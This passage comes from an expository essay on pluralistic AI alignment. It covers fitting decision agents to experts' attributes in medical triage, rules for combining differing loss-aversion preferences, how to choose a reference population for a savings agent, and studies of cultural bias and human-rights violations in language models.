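To fit a model to an attribute, Hu and colleagues put its definition in the prompt, along with a description of how a high or low scorer behaves. This is like persona prompting, but it describes a value instead of a person. They took five answers with the intended prompt and five with the opposite prompt, and counted each answer to the opposite prompt as a vote against that choice. The best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, matched 83 percent of high targets and 86 percent of low ones. Without the attribute prompt, it scored about 50 percent on both. Fifty percent is the baseline because a model that ignores the target gives the same answer for high and low targets,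 and is right for one of them. Falcon, a smaller model, never scored clearly above 50 percent.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents open-source software for comparing such methods. On the same scenarios, four newer models matched 66 to 75 percent of targets with a prompt alone. Kaleido, a model trained to judge whether an action supports or opposes a given value, matched 81 to 83 percent. It scored 100 percent on protocol focus, which has only three scenarios, but 50 percent on fairness.

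Ravichandran and colleagues also tried to match Americans' survey answers by telling the models a person's region, education or income. This raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 6.8 percentage points, far less than in triage. The comparison favors the triage method because the triage options were each written to express the attribute. Still, it is a reason for a designer to measure an expert's values directly instead of inferring them from the expert's background.

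Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, report frequent labelling errors in the scenarios, which they corrected before expanding the set to 200. On the new set, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, matched 88 percent of high targets but only 22 percent of low ones when it answered directly. When it first listed the relevant facts, scored how much each mattered for the target, and added up the scores, it matched 90.5 percent of high targets and 68 percent of low ones. An expert who scores low on these attributes would therefore be copied less accurately than one who scores high, probably because low targets go against the model's own tendencies.

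Real experts have several attributes at once. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) have a language model rate every option on each attribute from 0 to 1, and code then picks the option closest to the target profile. Suppose the target is 0.9 for fairness and 0.3 for risk aversion. An option rated 0.8 on both is 0.51 away, and an option rated 0.6 for fairness and 0.4 for risk aversion is 0.32 away, so the agent picks the second option even though it is less fair. The same ratings can be used for any other target, so switching between experts takes little extra computation. But someone has to choose the attributes, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) notes that deciding which ones are acceptable can be subjective or arbitrary.

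The approach also works outside medicine. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) fitted agents to three invented customers with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1. GPT-4, GPT-5 and an older method that looks up similar past cases matched the customers about equally well. Because the customers were invented, the experiment tests whether an agent can follow a profile, not whether a profile can capture a real person.

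### Do people trust an agent that decides as they do?

In the Moment counts the agent as successful if experts would hand decisions to it. Participants see several decision makers' choices without knowing which came from a machine and then rate or choose between them.

In the first full trial by Cohn and colleagues, with 32 military and civilian medical staff, a closer match did not significantly predict trust. They simplified the scenarios, added injury scores and tried again. This time the match predicted trust for the priority on saving lives, but not reliably for the priority on patients' later quality of life. It predicted trust for both only after the team rescored the same data with a new method. Because they chose that method after seeing disappointing results, it needs to be tested on new participants.

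Later results are stronger. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report on 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. The study used each person's answers to select a closely matched agent and a badly matched one, and also showed them a baseline agent that ignored their attributes. Given the choice between the matched agent and the baseline, people chose the matched one 85 percent of the time. Kitware, a company that builds agents for the programme, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that 85 percent was the goal for the second phase, up from 60 percent. People's measured attributes also predicted their behaviour in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise.

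The match correlated much more weakly with trust ratings, at about 0.22, so it accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. The correlation would probably be even lower among agents in ordinary use, because the experiment deliberately included badly matched ones.

People can also trust an agent because it agrees with them, even when their own judgment has little basis. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage problems to 263 civilians with no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI made the same choice as the participant. An agent fitted to a poor decision maker might therefore win that person's trust while repeating their mistakes. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that whether to delegate should also depend on how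 accurate the agent's beliefs are and what actions it can take.

Patients may not share the medic's view of a good match either. McVay and colleagues measured, among other attributes, how much a medic favors members of their own unit. A medic who favors their own unit may well prefer an agent that does the same, but a wounded soldier from another unit has reason to object.

### One bet and two groups

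An agent that serves many people at once needs a rule for combining their preferences. About half of the American public is loss tolerant. In a hypothetical population with a similar split, half the people have a loss-aversion coefficient λ of 0.7 and the other half have a λ of 2.5. Everyone is offered an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10. With linear values, the bet is worth 6 − 5λ dollars, so a person accepts it if λ is below 1.2. It is worth $2.50 to the loss-tolerant half and −$6.50 to the loss-averse half.

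| Method | λ the agent uses | Decision | People whose own choice it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average | 1.6 | Refuses | 50% |
| Mixture of types, nothing known about the user | 0.7 or 2.5 at random | Accepts half the time | 50% |
| Mixture of types, after one answer from the user | The likelier of 0.7 and 2.5 | Depends on the answer | 96% |
| Hierarchical model, 5 people measured per group | 1.3 and 1.9 | Refuses for both groups | 50% |
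| Hierarchical model, 40 people measured per group | 0.88 and 2.32 | Accepts for the bold group only | 100% |
| Local settings, two towns split 75 to 25 and 25 to 75 | 1.15 and 2.05 | Accepts in the bolder town only | 75% |
| Strictest limit | 2.5 | Refuses | 50% |

*Averaging* needs the least data because a modest sample of the whole population is enough. The average agent values the bet at −$2 and always refuses it, though half the people would accept. Nobody has its λ of 1.6, and that single value doesn't show the split. Small groups hardly affect the average. If only 5 percent of people had a λ of 0.7, the average would be 2.41.

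Averaging can also happen unintentionally. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), which models how people would share out scarce aid, cites a 2023 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues about rewards learned from people's comparisons. If people's priorities differ in ways the data don't record, a single fitted reward ranks options by *Borda count*, which scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. Suppose 55 percent of people rank three aid plans A, B, C and 45 percent rank them B, C, A. A is preferred to B by 55 percent and to C by 55 percent, so it scores 110. B is preferred to A by 45 percent and to C by everyone, so it scores 145 and wins, although most people prefer A. Without C, which everyone ranks below B, A would win. Nowak warns that in other cases the top-ranked option can harm a minority.

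A *mixture* estimates a separate λ for each type, along with the type's share of the population, and predicts choices by weighting the types by their shares. The agent still has to work out which type it is serving. If it picks a type at random, it accepts as often as the population does but makes the wrong choice for each person half the time. It can instead ask the user about one such bet and follow the likelier type. With a choice precision β of 1, a bold user would accept this bet 92 percent of the time and a cautious one almost never, so an agent that asks is right for 96 percent of people.

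Real types are harder to separate. AllotNet uses facts about each person to decide how to weight its eight types. Nowak tested it on a simulated population with known types and about 98 million usable choices. It scored 0.67 for sorting people into groups, on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each simulated session had only about 17 usable choices, which may be too few to place everyone correctly however many sessions there are. Nowak has not yet trained the model on real data. A mixture with few types can also merge a small group into a larger one, which hides the small group as much as averaging would.

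A *hierarchical model* gives each group its own estimate but pulls it towards the overall average, especially when the group has little data. In a simple version,

group's λ = w × group's measured average + (1 − w) × overall average,

where w = n / (n + 10) and n is the number of people measured in the group. The 10 is invented. In practice it depends on how noisy the measurements are compared with the real differences between groups.

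Suppose the bold group's measured average is exactly 0.7. With 40 people measured, the group's estimate is 0.88 and the agent accepts for its members, but with only five, the estimate is 1.3 and the agent refuses. The group needs at least nine people measured to get the decision its members want. The cautious group gets its preferred decision at any sample size, because the overall average is on its side of 1.2. Borrowing data from other groups therefore protects a small group from random error, but it also treats the group as more typical than it is.

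That trade-off is often worthwhile. Nowak cites guidance recommending about 200 respondents per subgroup, so separate estimates for 30 groups would require about 6,000 people. Hierarchical models are the established choice for smaller samples, and Nowak plans to compare AllotNet with one. The rescoring method of Cohn and colleagues similarly uses a larger population's answers to interpret a few choices by one person. If that population contains nobody like the person, the resulting profile may be wrong. Many hierarchical models also assume that individual differences follow a bell curve. If the population has two peaks, these models pull individual estimates towards the gap between them.

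*Local settings* use a separate average for each place. If all the bold people live in one town and all the cautious people in another, everyone gets the decision they want. If both towns are half and half, both averages are 1.6 and nothing changes. Even in a town where 70 percent of people are bold, the average λ is 1.24, so the agent refuses a bet that most residents would take. Since most variation in attitudes to risk lies within countries, a national setting will often average over a split like this one. Local settings also need a full sample in every place, and they don't help a small group spread across all of them.

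The *strictest limit* takes the most cautious λ that any group would set. An agent using it refuses this bet, as the average agent does. On a bet of +$20 or −$10, the average agent accepts but the strictest agent refuses, because at a λ of 2.5 it needs a gain of more than $25. This rule lets a small cautious group veto a bet but gives a small bold group no influence. The rule needs a lot of data to apply safely, because the highest λ in a sample is often a measurement error, and measuring more people can only raise it. A designer could instead use the λ that 95 percent of people fall below, but would then ignore any cautious group smaller than 5 percent.

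Some decisions also have no strict direction. A higher λ makes an agent more cautious about losses, but in triage neither staying with the current patient nor switching to a new one is generally safer.

### Teachers of unequal skill

The groups so far have differed in what they want, but people who teach an agent can also want the same thing and differ in how well they choose it. Suppose one of two options, A and B, is better by one unit of value, and the agent doesn't know which. An expert with a β of 3 chooses A, and two novices with a β of 1 choose B.

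A majority vote favours B. If the agent knows each teacher's β, the odds that A is better are

exp(3 − 1 − 1) = e ≈ 2.7 to 1,

or 73 percent. Each teacher's vote counts in proportion to β, so it takes three novices to balance one expert. An agent that assumes a β of 1 for everyone puts the probability that A is better at only 27 percent. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β helped a good deal when people made many errors, which suggests that a designer should measure it for each teacher instead of assuming a common value. Since professionals are often good at some tasks and bad at others, one β per teacher may still be too few.

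Less precise teachers can be useful for learning how much better one option is than another. The expert picks the better option 99.8 percent of the time when the gap is two units and 99.99 percent when it is three, so a hundred choices would hardly distinguish the two gaps. The novice picks it 88 and 95 percent of the time, a difference that is easier to detect. An agent that has to trade one goal against another needs to know both which option is better and by how much.

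All this depends on knowing who is skilled. Teachers who often disagree with the rest may simply have different values, so disagreement alone doesn't show that they are unreliable. Suppose 90 percent of the teachers have a λ of 2.5 and 10 percent have a λ of 0.7. The minority will accept bets that everyone else refuses, and those choices match what they want. An agent that assumes a single shared λ will treat the choices as mistakes and give the minority's answers little weight, which removes their values from the data as if they were noise.

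A designer can reduce this risk by testing skill on questions with known answers, such as which of two bets pays more on average. A teacher who answers these correctly and still accepts the +$12 or −$10 bet probably has a different attitude to losses, and belongs in a separate group.

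## On what grounds should the reference population be chosen?

No single population can supply every limit on an agent. Suppose an agent decides how much of a household's retirement savings to put into shares. The household knows best what the money is for, but it may know little about investing. Professional advisers know more, but their advice partly reflects their own attitudes to risk. Limits that protect other people need a further justification, because neither the household nor its adviser would bear the harm.

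### Five answers for a savings agent

One answer is to calibrate the agent to the people it serves, because they own the money and live with the result. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines two arguments for letting the people affected set an AI's limits. The first is that people may know better than experts what is good for them, and the second is that an agent that enforces other people's standards may coerce its users. The coercion argument depends on whether users can switch agents. A pension scheme that makes every member use the same cautious agent imposes that caution on them, but members who can easily switch to one that takes more risk are not coerced.

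A household's attitude to risk can also change with the advice it gets. *Financial Advisors and Risk-Taking* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and colleagues, 2018) found that Canadian clients became more willing to take financial risks the longer they stayed with an adviser. An agent that regularly recalibrates to its user may therefore be recalibrating to preferences that its own advice has changed.

Another answer is to include everyone the agent's actions affect, such as a partner, children, and taxpayers who would support the household if its savings ran out. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the set of preferences everyone shares shrinks rapidly as more people are included. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest giving priority, and in some cases a veto, to the people most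 exposed to a harm, who also tend to know more about it. A partner could then block a gamble with joint savings, but a taxpayer's tiny stake wouldn't justify a say in the household's λ. Including everyone affected works better for setting limits on harm to others than for choosing how much risk people take with their own money.

A designer could instead copy the people who perform best, if they do perform well. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, asked 424 independent advisers in Germany, and 450 lay people with basic financial knowledge, how much hypothetical investors should put into risky assets. Nobody earned commission on the answers. The advisers recommended putting about 4.5 percentage points less into such assets than the lay people did. They responded more strongly to the investor's age and risk tolerance, but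 also to their own risk aversion and income.

Calibrating an agent to advisers instead of peers would make it recommend less risk to some users and more to others. Professionals tended to recommend less risk than peers would for graduates over 50, and more for young people with less education. The investors were hypothetical, so the study can't show whose advice was better. Rumpf and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Linnainmaa and others, in which advisers chose expensive funds and chased past returns with their own money. The advisers trailed simple index-type benchmarks by about as much as their clients did, even after leaving the industry. Removing commissions would therefore not be enough to make such advisers worth copying.

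A representative sample of humanity gives no country or profession a special say. Its defenders can also appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which Steingrüber and Baum discuss. If people judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, but it becomes less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong. Only 40 percent of the American public refused the bet to win $10 or lose $12, which loses money on average. If refusing is the right answer and 101 such people vote independently, the majority gets it right only about 2 percent of the time.

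The last answer is an ideal, like the careful person of negligence law. For savings, the equivalent is the *prudent investor*, the standard for trustees, who manage money for other people. A comment in the Maine Legislature's *LD 1618* compares this standard to the "reasonable person" of tort law and says that a prudent trustee behaves as other trustees in a similar position would. The Utah Code's *Standard of care* (2025) requires reasonable care, skill and caution, with risk and return objectives suited to the particular trust. A version from the Florida House of Representatives adds that trustees with special skills have a duty to use them. By analogy, an agent that forecasts better than people shouldn't limit itself to their accuracy.

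The Utah rule also requires trustees to judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio. Many measurements of λ come from bets that people consider one at a time, so an agent that applied such a λ to each share separately would break this rule. The ideal's weakness is that it contains no numbers, so someone has to supply them, as with the reference driver. If designers take them from how trustees usually behave, and most trustees pay too much for funds, the agent will too.

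### Skill from experts, aims from those affected

An attractive compromise takes facts and methods from experts and goals from the people affected. A standard formula from portfolio theory shows how this could work:

share in risky assets = expected extra return / (a × variance),

where a is the household's aversion to risk. Suppose that shares return 4 percentage points a year more than a safe account on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The variance is then 0.04 and the formula becomes 1/a. A household with an a of 2 should hold half its savings in shares, and one with an a of 4 should hold a quarter. Experts estimate the return and the variance, and the household supplies a.

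Measuring a is difficult. Suppose a household says it wants a quarter of its savings in shares. If it knows the extra return is 4 points, its a is 4. But if it thinks the extra return is only 2 points, its a is 2, and with accurate information it would want half its savings in shares. A designer who assumes the household is well informed will mistake its pessimism for a dislike of risk, because the designer can't separate wants from errors by looking at behaviour alone. Such errors are common. Rumpf and colleagues cite a survey in which 48 percent of Germans didn't know that shares have the highest expected long-term returns.

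The designer can ask separately what return the household expects, or explain the evidence and ask again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preferences formed with better information a partial solution, because people's values can also change for reasons other than learning. When a client takes more risk after years with an adviser, it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from knowledge and how much from trust in the adviser.

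Some of what people call risk tolerance depends on their finances rather than on skill or preference. A household without a cash reserve may have to sell after a crash, even if its members are calm about losses. An adviser may recognize this constraint more clearly than the household does.

Relying on experts for knowledge can also go wrong, because the portfolio an adviser recommends reflects the adviser's preferences as well as their knowledge. Rumpf and colleagues cite a Canadian study by Foerster and colleagues in which differences between advisers explained one and a half times as much of the variation in risk-taking as all the recorded characteristics of their clients. Asking experts for forecasts, costs and likely consequences is safer than asking which portfolio they would choose.

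Steingrüber and Baum divide the work more finely, into identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them and combining them into a verdict. The household might mention retirement and a child's education, and an adviser might add inflation and the cost of long-term care. The household could then decide how much each reason matters. They conclude that experts alone may not be enough, and that the same may be true of the public, but they leave open which steps each group should handle.

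### Closeness to WEIRD values and human rights

An agent calibrated to local people may acquire their prejudices as well as their patience. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen for this problem. They gave the models questions from the World Values Survey, which people in 66 countries had answered between 2017 and 2022. For each question, they compared the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers in each country, then averaged the similarity across questions.

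They then ranked the countries by similarity to each model and compared that ranking with rankings by five measures of how WEIRD a country is: whether it is Western, its years of schooling, industrial performance, income and political rights. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

The researchers used GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM to check every answer for human rights violations under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three models flagged it as breaking an article. Two of the researchers also classified 150 answers by hand under the Universal Declaration, with an expert settling their disagreements, and the models' results matched these classifications 91 percent of the time.

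| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with being Western | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Correlation with schooling | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with industry | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Correlation with income | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Correlation with political rights | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
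| Violations, Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 15.6% | 14.0% |
| Violations, ASEAN (South-East Asian) declaration | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| Violations, Arab charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| Violations, African charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to give answers that violated human rights. That figure matches the percentage-point gap between their violation rates and GPT-4's under the Universal Declaration. The gap largely disappears in a comparison with GPT-3.5, which Zhou and colleagues class as the most WEIRD of the five models. Qwen's violation rate was almost the same as GPT-3.5's, and BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters.

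Across the five models, the correlation between the "Western" score and the violation rate is about −0.6 for the Universal Declaration and about +0.6 for the ASEAN declaration. With only five models, either correlation could easily be due to chance. The models are also all old now, and they differ in size and training, which could affect their violation rates regardless of their cultural leanings.

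Some of the violations are clear, as when Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who can't father children "is not a real man". Others are doubtful. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often" when asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in a country's elections, and the judges counted this as a violation although it only describes what happens. The judges' error rate of about 9 percent is also larger than most of the gaps between models.

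In the survey, 91 percent of people in New Zealand said that it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23 percent in Tajikistan. These answers give stronger grounds for concern than the comparison of models, because matching an agent to Tajikistan's answers on this question would be a serious problem whatever that comparison shows.

### Cultural fit or universal standards?

Defenders of cultural fit can argue that a few doubtful percentage points don't justify giving everyone an agent with Western values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says the pursuit of a single aligned model rests on "an illusion of consensus". It criticises AI companies for defining appropriate behaviour for a global audience without being accountable to it, and suggests they might adapt a model's answers to users' differing preferences. Defenders can add that fitting an agent to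 the people it affects doesn't mean fitting it to a national majority, and that wives' answers, for example, should count for more on the question of wife-beating.

Defenders of universal standards can reply that asking the victims may not be enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's argument that people adapt their preferences to what is available, so someone with few options may come to accept bad treatment. The results under the regional charters also help the defenders' case, because the judges found violations at similar rates under all four documents. This suggests that the conflict isn't simply between Western rights and other people's values. However, the same language models read all four documents and may have interpreted them in much the same way.

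The positions are compatible if rights set the limits and local data determine the numbers within them. Suppose a savings agent works in a place where most people think husbands should control the family's money. It could use local data on patience and still show both owners of a joint account the balance. Zhou and colleagues suggest building human rights principles into models through *constitutional AI*, which trains a model on a written list of principles, but they expect this to help only partly.

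This arrangement does not settle where the limits lie. For example, Zhou and colleagues' two human annotators disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates human rights or is a personal preference. A parent who tells the agent to save more for a son than for a daughter raises the same kind of question.

### From how people decide to how an agent should

A deeper objection is that facts about how people decide can't settle how an agent should decide. Most American adults accepted a bet that loses a dollar on average, but that doesn't mean an agent should. *Justice After Identity* (2026) therefore treats human preferences as evidence relevant to alignment but denies that they are its final standard.

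One reply to the objection is to state the missing premise. If an agent that invests people's money should respect their attitudes to loss, then measurements of those attitudes matter. Using experts' data requires a different premise, such as that the agent should decide as the most successful people do. The data can therefore still be useful, but designers have to defend a premise, and that premise determines which population is relevant.

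Another option is to ask people directly what limits the agent should have. Steingrüber and Baum explain that because nobody can prove which limits are correct, the agreement of those affected might justify the limits politically. But they note that the rules of the vote need their own justification, and that the limits everyone accepts may be too weak to prevent much harm.

People who know that their answers will set the limits may also exaggerate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who would honestly rate a response 3 out of 10 and expects two others to rate it 6. By answering 0 instead, this person lowers the average from 5 to 4. The median is 6 either way, so a designer can reduce the incentive to exaggerate by using it instead of the average.

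A different view is that limits should come from the task and its hazards, not from a reference population. If a household spends €1,500 a month and could need six months to replace a lost income, the agent should keep €9,000 in cash, even if the household is willing to take more risk. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that an AI system's task typically implies hard constraints that the people consulted may not fully know about. For a savings agent, these could include penalties for early withdrawal.

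Hazard analysis can replace human data for some limits, but someone usually still has to judge how much risk is acceptable. Suppose six months of cash would be enough for 90 percent of households that lose an income, and a year would be enough for 99 percent. The task doesn't determine which reserve is right, because the larger one also means giving up returns. Hazard analysis also covers only dangers someone has thought of. Keeping an agent close to a base distribution of human actions can limit harms the analysis missed.

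### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with the standards appropriate to an agent's social role. They argue that developers already do this in part, because the raters who help train language models mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. Preferences then serve as data about a standard. For a savings agent, the standard might resemble a trustee's, and the agent would use the household's λ to determine how to meet that standard for that household.

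Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people with a stake in each role to negotiate its standards. If they can't agree, designers could ask what they would agree to under fair conditions. Where an agent has little effect on outsiders, people can use different agents. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops the idea of hypothetical agreement by having agents approximate the ideal bargain when they lack the time or computing power to work it out. *Positive Alignment* (2026) recommends that the documents governing a model include the standards for its role and justify them through fair deliberation.

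A newer criticism is that the role is often unclear. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) points out that people use the same AI system as a friend, a legal adviser or a therapist, and that what counts as honest differs between these roles. A lawyer in court may withhold facts that a friend should mention. Similarly, a savings agent could be a broker, which carries out orders, or a trustee, which may have to refuse them. Until someone settles which it is, the designer can't use role-based norms to decide whether the agent should copy a bold client.

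Negotiating standards also requires deciding, again, who takes part. Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone the system will affect. If the developer cannot ask them all, it can question a representative sample or let people elect or appoint representatives. In practice, developers have often recruited raters through crowd-work platforms. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model trained on such ratings has to generalise from the sampled raters to its users, as well as to new questions and answers.

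Conitzer and colleagues also ask whether everyone's answers should count equally. Elections usually treat voters alike, but a developer might give experienced raters more weight. Giving them more weight is easier to defend for questions about fees than for questions about how much loss a family should bear. Conitzer and colleagues have a similar concern about correcting people's biases, since this can remove valuable information and let someone discard inconvenient answers.

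### What a designer can disclose and test

Even if people disagree about the right population, a designer can tell them which one the agent was calibrated against. A useful disclosure would cover who took part and who was left out, when and where the study took place, what the task was, whether the stakes were real, which choice model the researchers fitted, and who decided which choices were mistakes. For example, a pensioner or a regulator can learn little from a loss-aversion figure of 2.25 alone, but can judge whether it suits its use if told that it is the median for 25 American graduate students choosing between gambles, published in 1992.

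The designer can then put in another population's numbers and see whether the agent's decisions change. The table shows this for even-chance bets, assuming that the value of money is linear. The first two values of λ are the cutoffs for the least and the most loss-averse thirds of American adults in the study by Chapman and colleagues. The others are the average of the published estimates and the students' median.

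| Possible gain or loss | λ = 0.57 | λ = 1.23 | λ = 1.955 | λ = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +€80 or −€100 | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| +€150 or −€100 | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| +€200 or −€100 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| +€300 or −€100 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

If nearly all the agent's decisions resemble the last row, the choice among these populations hardly matters. If many resemble the middle rows, the designer has to defend the choice or let the agent ask the household. A realistic test would use decisions the agent is likely to face and report how often the choice of population changes them and how much money is at stake. It should also replace all the jointly fitted parameters, not λ alone.

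Naming another country in the prompt is an unreliable way to change the reference population for an agent built on a language model. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) offers a better test design. It has models rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions, 50 times each, and compares the rankings before and after alignment training. The designer of a savings agent could train versions on different groups' data and run the same set of savings cases on each version, shuffling the options so that their order doesn't affect the comparison.

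These tests need repeating, because people's attitudes change. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests asking affected populations about their preferences periodically and updating the model's behaviour to match. For a savings agent, the people asked should include some who have never used it, since its advice may have influenced the attitudes of long-standing users.
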